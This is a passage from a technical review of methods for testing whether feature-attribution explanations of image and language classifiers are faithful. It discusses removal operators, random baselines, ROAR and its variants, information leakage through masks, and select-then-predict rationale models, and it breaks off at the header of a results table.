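The removal method also affected whether the experiment could separate good explanations from bad ones. Jain and colleagues removed the highest-scoring patches and counted how often the prediction changed. They used four sets of scores: LIME scores for the model itself, LIME scores for an otherwise identical model trained with a different random seed, LIME scores for the other type of network, and random scores. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, the model's own scores changed them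 fastest, followed by those of the model trained with a different seed, while the other two had little effect.

So any attribution method would have failed the test on ResNet-50. But LIME also removes parts of the input to compute its scores, so the black patches may also have distorted the scores before the test began. When the researchers varied the colour used for LIME's removals, the explanations for ResNet-50 agreed with one another hardly more than random ones did.

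### Matched random sets and win rates

A random baseline can take account of some of this damage, because the removal operator harms the random selections too. *ICE* builds a statistical test on this idea. It starts from a measure of how much of the model's prediction survives:

$$\text{retention}(r) = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here s(x) is the score the model gives its prediction on the full input, s(r) is the score when only the rationale remains under a given removal operator, and s(∅) is the score on an empty input. A retention of 1 means the rationale supports the prediction as well as the full text does, and 0 means it does so no better than an empty input. Subtracting s(∅) matters for models that favour one answer whatever the input. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, had already used a similar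 correction, with a sequence of zeros as the empty input.

Basu and Chakraborty illustrate the calculation with a film review, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives the positive label a score of 0.78 on the full text and 0.50 on an empty input. Attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive", and the score is 0.72 when everything else is deleted. The retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79.

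They then draw 50 random sets with the same number of tokens and calculate the retention of each. The win rate is the share of random sets that the rationale beats. In the example it beats 46 of the 50, a win rate of 92%, which they describe as strong faithfulness. When borrowed text replaces the other words, the same rationale's win rate is only 44%.

The 92% win rate for a single review would not be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. *ICE* also defines a p-value as the number of random sets that do at least as well as the rationale, plus 1, divided by 51. Four sets do at least as well here, so the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10. Win rates are convincing only when averaged over many examples.

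Very short texts also lower the win rate, because random sets are more likely to match the rationale and *ICE* counts a tie as a loss. A five-word text contains only ten different pairs of words, so about five of the 50 random sets would be identical to a two-word rationale. Even the best possible pair would win only about 45 times out of 50 on average, and a pair chosen at random would win about 45% of the time instead of 50%. The effect is negligible for longer texts.

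*ERASER* had already reported results for random tokens, and Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, divided each faithfulness score by its random baseline, so that values above 1 meant better than random. Basu and Chakraborty therefore overstate the gap when they present random baselines as something earlier benchmarks lacked. *ICE* does add a set of random baselines for each example, a significance test, and a comparison across removal operators.

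### How much the operator changes the verdict

The main experiment tests seven open-weight language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: classifying the sentiment of single sentences (SST-2) and of full IMDb reviews, inference between two sentences (e-SNLI), and classifying news items by topic (AG News). Basu and Chakraborty scored the tokens of 500 examples per task by attention and by gradient, and kept the top 20% of tokens. The table shows attention's win rates on the two tasks where the removal method mattered most.

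| Model | e-SNLI, deletion | e-SNLI, replacement | IMDb, deletion | IMDb, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0% | 68.2% | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| LFM2 2.6B | 66.6% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.4% | 42.6% | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 74.0% | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3% | 77.5% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.1% | 67.5% | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 63.7% | 65.5% | 84.6% | 80.5% |

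With Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention beats 86.4% of random selections under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement. The gradient's result barely changes, from 83.7% to 83.4%. Attention therefore looks slightly better than the gradient under deletion and far worse under replacement.

This 44-point gap is the paper's headline result, but it is an outlier. Across the 21 pairings of seven models with three short-text tasks, attention had a higher win rate with deletion than with replacement in two thirds of cases, and the median difference over all 21 was 1.7 points in favor of deletion. The second-largest gap is 11 points. On the long IMDb reviews, replacement gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review severely degrades the input, whereas replacement preserves its length. This is plausible, but they did not test it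 separately.

The paper recommends reporting results for both operators and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. In support, it examines four reviews where the gradient scores were highest on a word like "a" and missed the adjectives. These rationales had a win rate of 0% under both operators. This is somewhat reassuring, but choosing these cases relied on a human judgement that "a" could not have mattered to the model. The paper also finds almost no correlation between win rate and a rationale's overlap with human-marked evidence (absolute value below 0.04 for each of three models), so human judgement seems a poor guide to which rationales are faithful.

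It is also unclear how far the random control removes the artefacts of an operator. If it removed them completely, changing the operator would hardly change the win rate. But when Basu and Chakraborty tried padding or unknown-word tokens as masks for GPT-2, on 100 SST-2 sentences, the win rate of attention dropped from 59.8% to about 13%. Selecting the same number of random tokens as the rationale controls for the amount of text removed, but the random tokens may differ in position or kind, and an operator may treat those differently.

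### Win rates below one half

A win rate below 50% means random tokens usually preserve the prediction better than the top-scored ones. Basu and Chakraborty call this anti-faithfulness and report it in 18 of their 56 English deletion settings. Their table confirms the count, with four settings using attention and 14 using the gradient.

However, most of these results are close to chance. The win-rate figure uses the label "anti-faithful" only for values under 40%, and only two of the 18 are that low: the gradient with GPT-2 on e-SNLI (29.5%) and with DeepSeek on AG News (39.1%). The other 16 lie between 40.5% and 49.6%. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals for only five settings, with margins of roughly 2 to 6 points. If the remaining settings have margins of about 5 points, around half of the 18 are statistically indistinguishable from random selection. The 42.6% for Llama 3.2 under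 replacement is also close to chance. The text calls it anti-faithful, but a table in the appendix classes it as a random guess.

The lowest of the 18 values also depends on the prompt. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompts for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, and the gradient's win rates were 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6%. The model's accuracy was close to chance with all three, at 31% to 34%. The win rate does not depend on correct labels, so it can still be high for such a model. Attention, for example, reached 95.5% with one of the prompts.

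So the claim that a third of settings are worse than random is too strong. A safer reading is that the top fifth of tokens by gradient often did no better than a random fifth, which still counts against using them as a filter. The results also depend on how many tokens the filter keeps. For GPT-2 on German sentiment, the gradient beat attention when the filter kept 10% of the tokens (54.5% against 47.2%), but attention did much better when it kept half (66.6% against 42.0%).

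*ICE* also reports the share of individual examples on which a rationale beats random selection by a statistically significant margin. For BERT, this share was zero in 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and attribution method. LIME had the best sufficiency on SST-2, but only 11.4% of its rationales there were significantly better than random ones. The zeros are less damaging than they look, because the test's design makes them easy to get. With 100 random sets per example, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. If the correction for multiple tests runs over all 500 examples of a dataset, at least 50 rationales must beat all 100 of their random sets before any of them counts as significant, so a method that did this on 40 examples would score zero.

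### Soft masking and the number of words kept

A hard cut-off treats the highest-scoring token and the last one within the budget alike. Zhao and Aletras proposed soft masking in 2023 to use the scores themselves. They randomly zero parts of each token's embedding, zeroing less when the token's score is higher. They reported that the soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness favoured the more faithful explanations more consistently than the hard versions.

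In the form that Huang and Chan describe for current language models, the procedure zeroes whole tokens. A token with a score of 0.8 stays with a probability of 0.8 and becomes a row of zeros otherwise. The experimenter then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, compared with how far they move when the entire input is zero:

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_r)}{D_0}$$

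D₀ is the change caused by zeroing everything, and D_r is the change when the scores determine what stays. Higher values are better here, unlike for the sufficiency score in *ERASER*.

But the scores now also determine how much text is kept. The expected number of words kept equals the sum of the scores, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps most of the text. Huang and Chan measured this on IMDb reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients and two similar methods kept between 18 and 21. The random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients and 0.052 for attention. Random scores appeared to be better explanations only because they kept more of the review. Dividing by a random baseline would not fix this, because the baseline keeps a different number of words.

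Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to the same power, chosen to make the average score equal a target. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The ranking stays the same, but the expected number of words kept falls from 1.5 to 1.07. All methods then keep the same expected number of words, and the experimenter can repeat the comparison at targets from 5% to 95%.

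When the amount of text was equalised, every attribution method beat random scores on sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, for both Llama and Mistral, though no method was consistently best. The results for comprehensiveness were weaker. With one of the two models, removing words according to random scores changed the predictions on SST-2 more than removing them according to any of the eight attribution methods.

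On both measures, the methods beat random scores only at targets above about 50%. Huang and Chan leave open whether this is because the tasks need a lot of context or because the methods put the top few words in the wrong order. Whatever the reason, a filter that keeps a fifth of the text falls in the range where they found no advantage. The *ICE* results for a version of the same Llama model on SST-2 are similar. Under deletion, attention beat 53.2% of random selections and the gradient beat 46.0%.

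Huang and Chan acknowledge that the correction has limits. It still zeroes embeddings, so the inputs remain unnatural. Methods also do better under it if their scores are well calibrated across the whole text. The attribution method introduced in the same paper is designed to produce such scores, and it does best on the paper's comprehensiveness measure. Methods designed to pick out a few decisive words may do better under a hard cut-off.

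### A concentrated score that did no better than chance

An attribution method can put nearly all of its weight on a few tokens that do not decide the answer. *The Answer Is Not the State* (Liao and Li, 2026) gives an example from diffusion language models. These models start with a response made entirely of mask tokens and fill in positions over many steps, in an order that can vary rather than running from left to right.

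Liao and Li gave such models new evidence after the models had written much of their reasoning and chosen an answer. When they masked only the answer and let the model fill it in again, it often gave the same answer, because the old reasoning was still there. They therefore masked parts of the reasoning too, to find which tokens had to be masked before the model would follow the correct evidence.

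The first of two token scores, a coupling score, measured how much hiding the answer changed the probability of each token in the reasoning. The top quarter of tokens held 97.3% of the total score, but masking the highest-ranked tokens did no better than masking an equal number of random ones. The second, a leave-one-out score, measured how much hiding each token of the reasoning changed the probability of the answer. Masking the half of the tokens that ranked highest on this score gave an accuracy 16.8 percentage points higher than the average from masking five random selections of the same size (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 25.2).

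The coupling score failed because it measured the answer's influence on the reasoning, while the repair depended on the reasoning's influence on the answer. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.115. We can't infer from a score's concentration whether it measures the right thing, as the random control immediately showed.

Even the better score did not isolate a small set of decisive tokens. Masking the highest-scoring three quarters of the tokens raised accuracy to 70%, compared with 46% for masking the answer alone and 99% for masking all of the reasoning. These figures come from two models and 50 development questions. The experiment differs from filtering an input, since Liao and Li removed high-scoring tokens from text the model had written itself. But it avoids one of the main weaknesses of the other tests, because mask tokens are a normal part of a diffusion model's input.

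### Training models to accept incomplete input

If a model performs poorly on masked text because its training data contained none, one solution is to include some. Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary inputs and on copies with random tokens removed. This made accuracy up to 22.9 points more robust on incomplete inputs and lowered it by an average of 0.7 points on complete ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores also changed, so in ordinary models these scores had partly reflected the lack of incomplete text in training.

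Jain and colleagues found something similar in vision. After they retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches removed at random, it changed its predictions much less often when patches were removed. The same training made little difference to the vision transformer, which suggests that the need for retraining depends on the architecture and the removal operator.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* uses masked fine-tuning, which trains a masked language model to give sensible predictions with any combination of tokens hidden, from none to all. A statistical test then checks whether the masked inputs in the experiment resemble the model's training inputs. This check is useful because an attribution method may produce masks that random masking rarely would, for example by always keeping adjectives.

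F-Fidelity (Zheng et al., 2025) also fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before testing explanations. Basu and Chakraborty see it as complementary to their own approach. Fine-tuning directly addresses the model's unfamiliarity with altered inputs, but it requires access to the model's weights and a separate round of training for each dataset, so F-Fidelity can't be used on models that a company offers only through an API.

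Masking suits diffusion language models best, because they learn from masked text. During training, each token is masked with a probability that varies from 0 to 1, so the model sees text ranging from nearly complete to fully masked. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds on this property in Steerling-8B, a diffusion model from Guide Labs. The paper counts an attribution as faithful only if it correctly predicts the effect of an intervention on the input, and only if the model's training covered that kind of intervention. Replacing a token with a mask meets the second condition in Steerling-8B but not in a standard language model.

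Meeting that condition gives the experimenter less reason to suspect that the mask itself caused a change in prediction, but it does not ensure that the scores are right. The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. The loss in capability may therefore be modest, though the company made the comparison itself.

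Any test that adapts a model to check an explanation is still open to the objection that the adapted model may work differently from the original. Suppose a hospital wants to know why its classifier flagged a patient's notes. Fine-tuning a copy on masked notes may teach it to rely on several symptoms, because any one of them could be missing. An explanation that correctly identifies the single word the original relied on could then fail the test on the copy. A wrong explanation could also pass, if the copy uses the words it names and the original does not.

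Hase and colleagues raise this objection against using a separate model for evaluation, and it applies even more strongly to benchmarks such as ROAR, which retrain models on the altered data. They propose training the model on incomplete inputs from the beginning and using that same model for the actual task. The test then evaluates the model that people rely on, though training it this way lowers accuracy by 0.7 points. A model already in use would have to be replaced to apply this method. Otherwise, the experimenter can only test the original with several removal operators and matched random selections, and some of the disagreement between operators will have no clear explanation.

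## Removing tokens and retraining the model

The most thorough remedy for distribution shift is to filter the training data as well and train a new model on it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) built the ROAR ("remove and retrain") benchmark on this idea in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They filtered pixels in photographs, and other researchers later adapted the method to text.

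### How ROAR works

1. **Train a model** on the full dataset.
2. **Score every pixel** of every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
3. **Remove a fixed share.** In each image, the highest-scoring pixels get the average colour value instead of their own. Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
4. **Train a new model from scratch** on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They did this five times per setting, because training runs differ slightly.
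5. **Repeat with random pixels** and compare.

If the scores are good, accuracy should fall further than with random removal. A second control was the Sobel filter, which finds edges in an image without using a model.

The experiments used ResNet-50 on three datasets: ImageNet (1.28 million training images of many kinds of object), Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). Testing 18 scoring methods required 540 altered datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, says the work involved has limited ROAR to small-scale use, but considers it one of the more defensible tests because it controls for distribution shift.

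The main evidence for retraining is a comparison by Hooker and colleagues. When they removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5% without retraining, but new models trained on such pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the original model's drop therefore came from unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network) all seemed to work when the model wasn't retrained. After retraining, however, removing their top-ranked pixels usually lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every removal level, but in their results, removing the top 10% of pixels ranked by guided backpropagation lowered accuracy slightly more than removing a random 10% on all three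 datasets.

SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of an image, mostly failed too. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

### Keeping the top-scored features

Keep-and-retrain, the counterpart of ROAR, is the test closest to filtering. It keeps the top-scored pixels, removes the rest and retrains the model, and accuracy should stay high if the scores are good. Hooker and colleagues also ran this test but gave it little weight because the methods' results differed much less than under ROAR.

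Removing the top 90% of pixels leaves the bottom 10%, so the two tests can be compared with equal amounts of the image left. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained models, in percent. With all pixels, accuracy was 66.7% on Birdsnap and 76.7% on ImageNet.

| Scores used | Birdsnap, top tenth kept | Birdsnap, bottom tenth kept | ImageNet, top tenth kept | ImageNet, bottom tenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
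| Random | 37.2 | 38.1 | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| Sobel filter | 44.8 | 44.3 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 57.5 | 56.1 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 62.6 | 60.3 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 62.6 | 59.8 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 55.3 | 12.4 | 63.3 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 55.0 | 9.2 | 53.4 | 10.4 |

Keeping only the tenth of pixels that integrated gradients ranks highest preserves almost the full accuracy on Birdsnap (first column), but keeping the lowest-ranked tenth does nearly as well. Both beat a random tenth by more than 20 points, so high accuracy on the top-ranked pixels can't show that the ranking was right.

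VarGrad shows the opposite pattern. The tenth of the input it ranks lowest is nearly useless, which makes it the best method in the table under ROAR. On ImageNet, keeping its top 30% beats random selection, by 69.9% to 67.0%. But keeping only its top tenth gives accuracy ten points lower than keeping a random tenth, so at that budget it would be the worst filter. ROAR results are therefore a poor guide to how well a method filters.

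### Why the lowest-ranked pixels can be so useful

A low-ranked pixel can still have a large effect on the model's output, because gradients and integrated gradients give negative scores as well as positive ones, and the most negative scores rank last. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call this the sign issue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* and prove that it can distort ROAR.

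Suppose a classifier sorts photos of cars and trucks, and wheels count slightly more towards "truck". ROAR removes the wheels from truck photos, where they get positive scores, but leaves them in car photos, where their scores are negative. A new model trained on these pictures can recognise a car by its wheels alone, although wheels barely separated the two classes before.

Ranking pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, should reduce the problem. Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which gives the same ranking, and the three basic methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random. The improvement was modest, so the sign is probably not the whole explanation.

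Cai and colleagues prefer keep-and-retrain because a method can pass it by finding enough of what the model used. To pass ROAR, a method must find everything in the image that could reveal the class, including things the model never learned to use. On three small image datasets with 90% of the pixels removed, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random selection under ROAR, while integrated gradients consistently did best under keep-and-retrain.

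The experimenters take this ranking as a sign that the test works, because theory predicts that integrated gradients should win. This is somewhat circular, since the test is meant to find out whether the theory holds in practice. Integrated gradients may also have had an advantage, because they filled the gaps with the same baseline value that the method uses to compute its scores.

Their faster variant seems more useful for judging explanations. It tunes only the network's final layer, on a tenth of the training data, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the original model unchanged. With this variant, integrated gradients did no better than random on ImageNet for a Swin transformer, whichever end of the ranking was removed first. One of the two causes they suggest is cancellation. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1,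 1), the gradient is zero all along the path, so both inputs get a score of zero even though changing either one would change the output.

### Redundancy and rescoring

ROAR's second weakness is that it can fail a faithful attribution method when the input contains redundant evidence, and retraining makes this problem worse. In a review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model may rely entirely on "great", and a faithful method would give that word the highest score. ROAR masks "great" and trains a new model, which learns to use "liked" instead. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful method fails the test.

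A failure under ROAR is therefore inconclusive. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this and hoped that testing several removal levels would reveal the problem, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is removed.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more direct solution called Recursive ROAR. The method masks the top 10% of tokens, trains a new model, computes new scores from that model, masks the next 10%, and so on. Once "great" is masked, the new model relies on "liked", so a faithful method ranks "liked" first and the next round masks it.

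They checked this on a made-up dataset from the original ROAR paper, in which each example has 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The hidden number z determines the label y. Only the first four entries of **a** are non-zero, so only four features contain information about z, and these four are largely redundant. All the features share the noise η in different proportions, and **ε** adds a little separate noise to each. Madsen and colleagues fitted a linear model and used its weights as the scores. Recursive ROAR produced exactly the same curve as removing the four informative features first. Plain ROAR produced a worse curve, even though a linear model's weights describe it about as faithfully as any scores could.

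For the main experiment they used eight text datasets and two models: an older recurrent network with a single attention layer, and RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT. Their summary score compares each method's accuracy curve with the curve for random masking:

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked}}$$

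A score of 0% means no better than random, and 100% means that accuracy immediately falls to its lowest level. The table covers six of the datasets. In bAbI-3, a model answers questions by combining three sentences from a simple artificial story. In the diabetes task, it detects the disease from hospital records about 2,200 tokens long.

| Dataset | Recurrent, attention | Recurrent, gradient | Recurrent, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
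|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDb (sentiment) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI (inference) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method is best for every task and model. Integrated gradients is the best of these on both sentiment tasks and worse than random on SNLI with the recurrent network, but it is the best on SNLI with RoBERTa. Some of the differences are uncertain, especially on bAbI-3 with RoBERTa, where the confidence intervals are very wide. Still, the results vary clearly enough to rule out a general recommendation, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that one has to test each combination of task and model. They also point out that integrated gradients takes about 50 times as much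 computation as the plain gradient, which these results rarely justify.

Rescoring made a practical difference on the diabetes records, which are full of repetition. The gradient method passed there only under Recursive ROAR.

The largest drops in accuracy usually came within the first 10% or 20% of tokens masked, so the scores seem to be better for picking out the top few tokens than for ordering the rest. This is mildly encouraging for filters that keep only a few tokens, though removing the top tokens does not show that they would suffice alone. On SNLI, where the experimenters masked only one of the two sentences, models still got 67% and 71% of answers right with that whole sentence masked, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. A filter tested on this dataset could therefore delete one sentence completely and still score well above that baseline.

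### When the gaps give away the class

Sign and redundancy concern what remains in the input, but the position of the gaps can also carry information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which a classifier is trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, and ROAR paints over it. The new model is trained without the object but can easily learn the answer from the position of the painted patch.

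They express the problem as an identity. Here C is the class, x′ is the altered image, M is the pattern of removed pixels, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells us about another:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test ought to measure. The second is the information in the pattern itself. The third can offset the second, but it is zero when the gaps are plainly visible, because the altered image then reveals the whole pattern. A fixed fill colour makes the gaps visible, so all the information the pattern carries about the class is included in the result.

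Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the patterns of which pixels were removed and no pixel values. With patterns from one version of integrated gradients, the network's accuracy approached 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

This probably explains much of the strange symmetry in the Birdsnap figures. If the pattern of gaps shows the outline of a bird, it does so whether the top or the bottom of the ranking is kept. Even the Sobel filter, which doesn't use the classifier, does better than random selection in both cases.

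Leakage makes a method look less faithful under ROAR, where accuracy is supposed to fall, and more faithful under keep-and-retrain, where accuracy is supposed to stay high. Madsen and colleagues point out that under Recursive ROAR, leakage can't make a method look more faithful than it is. In a filtering experiment, it can.

In text, they explain, the leak arises because benchmarks usually compute the scores for the correct label, which an ordinary user would not have. If "bad" counts strongly towards negative sentiment, the experimenter masks it in negative reviews and may leave it in positive ones ("not bad at all"). Any review that still contains "bad" must then be positive. In their bAbI-3 results with RoBERTa, accuracy rose slightly with 60% of tokens masked, which should be impossible if masking only removed information. A selector trained to choose the text can learn to exploit such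 a leak.

For images, Rong and colleagues developed ROAD ("remove and debias"), which replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the removed pixels much harder for a network to detect. With a fixed fill colour, the rankings of eight attribution methods under top-first and bottom-first removal were uncorrelated (−0.01). With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so they concluded that retraining was no longer necessary. Without retraining, evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

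ROAD doesn't work for text, because it fills gaps by averaging their neighbors, and words like "not" and "film" have no average. A mask token shows the model exactly where each gap is. Deleting tokens leaves no such marks, but the number of words left and which words they are can still reveal the label.

### A less informative map with a better score

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) raises a more basic objection to ROAR. By the data-processing inequality, blurring an attribution map without using any information about the model or the data can't add to what the map reveals about the model. If ROAR measured how much a map reveals about the model, blurring should never systematically improve the map's score.

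An example with a two-pixel image shows that an attribution map can do better under ROAR after losing its information about the model. The first pixel is the label and the second is a coin toss. The original map gives a score of 2 to the pixel that matters more to the model and 1 to the other. Removing the top-scored pixel therefore removes the label for some models but not for others. A modified map gives the first pixel the sum of both scores, which is always 3, and the second a number slightly below 3. The first pixel now always has the higher score, so removing it always removes the label, and the map gets a perfect result under ROAR. But the modified map is the same for every model, so it contains no information about any of them.

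The example is artificial, since a model that relied on the coin toss would be worthless as a classifier, but the experiments are more troubling. On three image datasets, Song and colleagues applied one of two simple blurring operations to nine kinds of map at three removal levels, for 81 comparisons per operation. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 74 comparisons with one operation and 76 with the other. It improved the ROAD result in 76 and 78, so hiding the gaps did not solve the problem. Some of the differences are small and the comparisons are not independent, but the overall direction is clear.

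The likely reason is that blurry maps remove compact regions. On CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, removing half of each picture as scattered random pixels left the retrained model with 71.0% accuracy, while removing half as one random rectangle left it with 28.2%. With 90% removed, the accuracies were 62.0% and 5.3% respectively. Neighbouring pixels resemble one another, so scattered gaps remove little information, while a large hole can cover the whole bird.

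Some of the advantage that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared have over removing scattered random pixels may come from the compactness of the regions they remove. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Removing random regions of similar shape would be a fairer control.

The same bias may not hold for text, and Song and colleagues don't claim that it does. Deleting a whole sentence may well remove more information than deleting the same number of scattered words, because readers can often guess scattered words from the words around them. But another sentence in the document may repeat what the deleted sentence said.

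### A geometric repair

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, argue that ROAR can fail to distinguish between attribution methods because it removes whole pixels. Suppose two images differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One method scores the pixels 1, 2 and 0, matching the differences, and another scores them 2, 1 and 0. A classifier can tell the images apart until both of the first two pixels are removed, so accuracy falls at the same point for both methods and ROAR rates them equal.

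GOAR instead treats the scores as a direction and moves the whole image some distance the opposite way. The result may not look like a natural image, and a new model could learn to recognise the class from the distortion. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, therefore makes the image more realistic before retraining. The experimenter repeats this at increasing distances and counts every image that a retrained model misclassifies at one or more of them.

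Park and colleagues report that the results agree with comparisons against known correct features. Cai and colleagues object to using generative models for removal, because the experimenter no longer controls exactly what changes. GOAR also helps little in judging a filter, because a filter has to keep or drop each token whole.

### Information in the data and reliance by the model

One objection to retraining is that the new model may work differently from the original. Hooker and colleagues reply that the two share an architecture, and that if accuracy falls after removal, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. They accept an exception for models that ignore part of their input, such as a decision stump, because a random ranking can then appear to beat the best possible one. They argue that deep networks are not like this because every feature can contribute.

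That reply is too optimistic. As Cai and colleagues point out, a trained network isn't guaranteed to use every relevant feature in proportion to its value. The random rectangles are a simple counterexample, because removing them makes accuracy collapse even though they were placed without using a model.

Hooker and colleagues also used a synthetic dataset with 16 features, 12 of them uninformative. They removed those 12 first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They consider the retrained result correct and the early drop without retraining misleading.

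But the original model does use those 12 features. Alone, they carry no information about the label, but they contain the shared noise η, and a least-squares model uses them to subtract that noise from the four informative features. For the formula above, its weights are proportional to **a** − c**d**, where c is a single number that is almost never zero, so all 16 features get a weight. Removing the 12 makes the original model fail because it relied on them, but a newly trained model learns to cancel the noise among the remaining four and does fine.

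Retraining measures how much information about the label remains in the data in a form that a new model of the same kind can learn to use. *NormLime* (2019), which compares attribution methods using a version of keep-and-retrain, states that it aims to measure this, not how much one trained model relies on the removed features. Retraining is the right test for someone who plans to train a new classifier on shortened documents, but not for someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

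## Training a predictor on the selected text alone

A new classifier for shortened documents can include the shortening step itself. In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads the whole text and picks a rationale, and a predictor answers from the rationale alone. Because the predictor is trained on rationales, it largely avoids the distribution shift that affects frozen models. Supporters also call these models faithful by construction, since the predictor can't use words it never receives.

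### Joint and separate training

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed the design for text in 2016 and trained the selector and predictor together. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. The selector gives each token a probability of being kept, a random draw determines which tokens are kept, and the predictor uses only those. Training minimises the prediction error plus two penalties. One grows with the number of tokens kept, and the other with the number of switches between kept and dropped tokens, which favours whole phrases.

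The selector either keeps or drops each token, and ordinary gradients can't pass through that choice. Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, which tries random selections and makes the successful ones more likely, but its results vary a lot between training runs. In 2019, Bastings, Aziz and Titov proposed HardKuma, which replaces the yes-or-no draw with a randomly drawn number from 0 to 1 that can be exactly 0 or 1, so gradients can pass through it.

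Joint training has a second difficulty, which Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) discuss in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*. The predictor may adapt too quickly to the poor rationales of an untrained selector, and the two then get stuck with a bad solution.

FRESH, the method that Jain and colleagues introduced, avoids both problems by training the parts separately:

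1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Score the tokens of every text with an attribution method, such as attention or gradients.
3. Keep either the k highest-scoring tokens or the unbroken span of k tokens with the highest total score.
4. Train a new classifier on these rationales, and test it on rationales too.

FRESH is much the same procedure as keep-and-retrain, except that the retrained model is the one meant for use. The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the rationale is meant to explain the second one. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the scores explained the first classifier.

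### Accuracy with a tenth to a third of the text

The table shows macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes, here out of 100) when each method keeps its top k tokens. All models use BERT or a close variant. Evidence Inference consists of clinical-trial abstracts. In MultiRC, the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct.

| Dataset and share kept | Full text | Joint, REINFORCE | Joint, HardKuma type | FRESH, gradient | FRESH, attention |
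|---|---|---|---|---|---|
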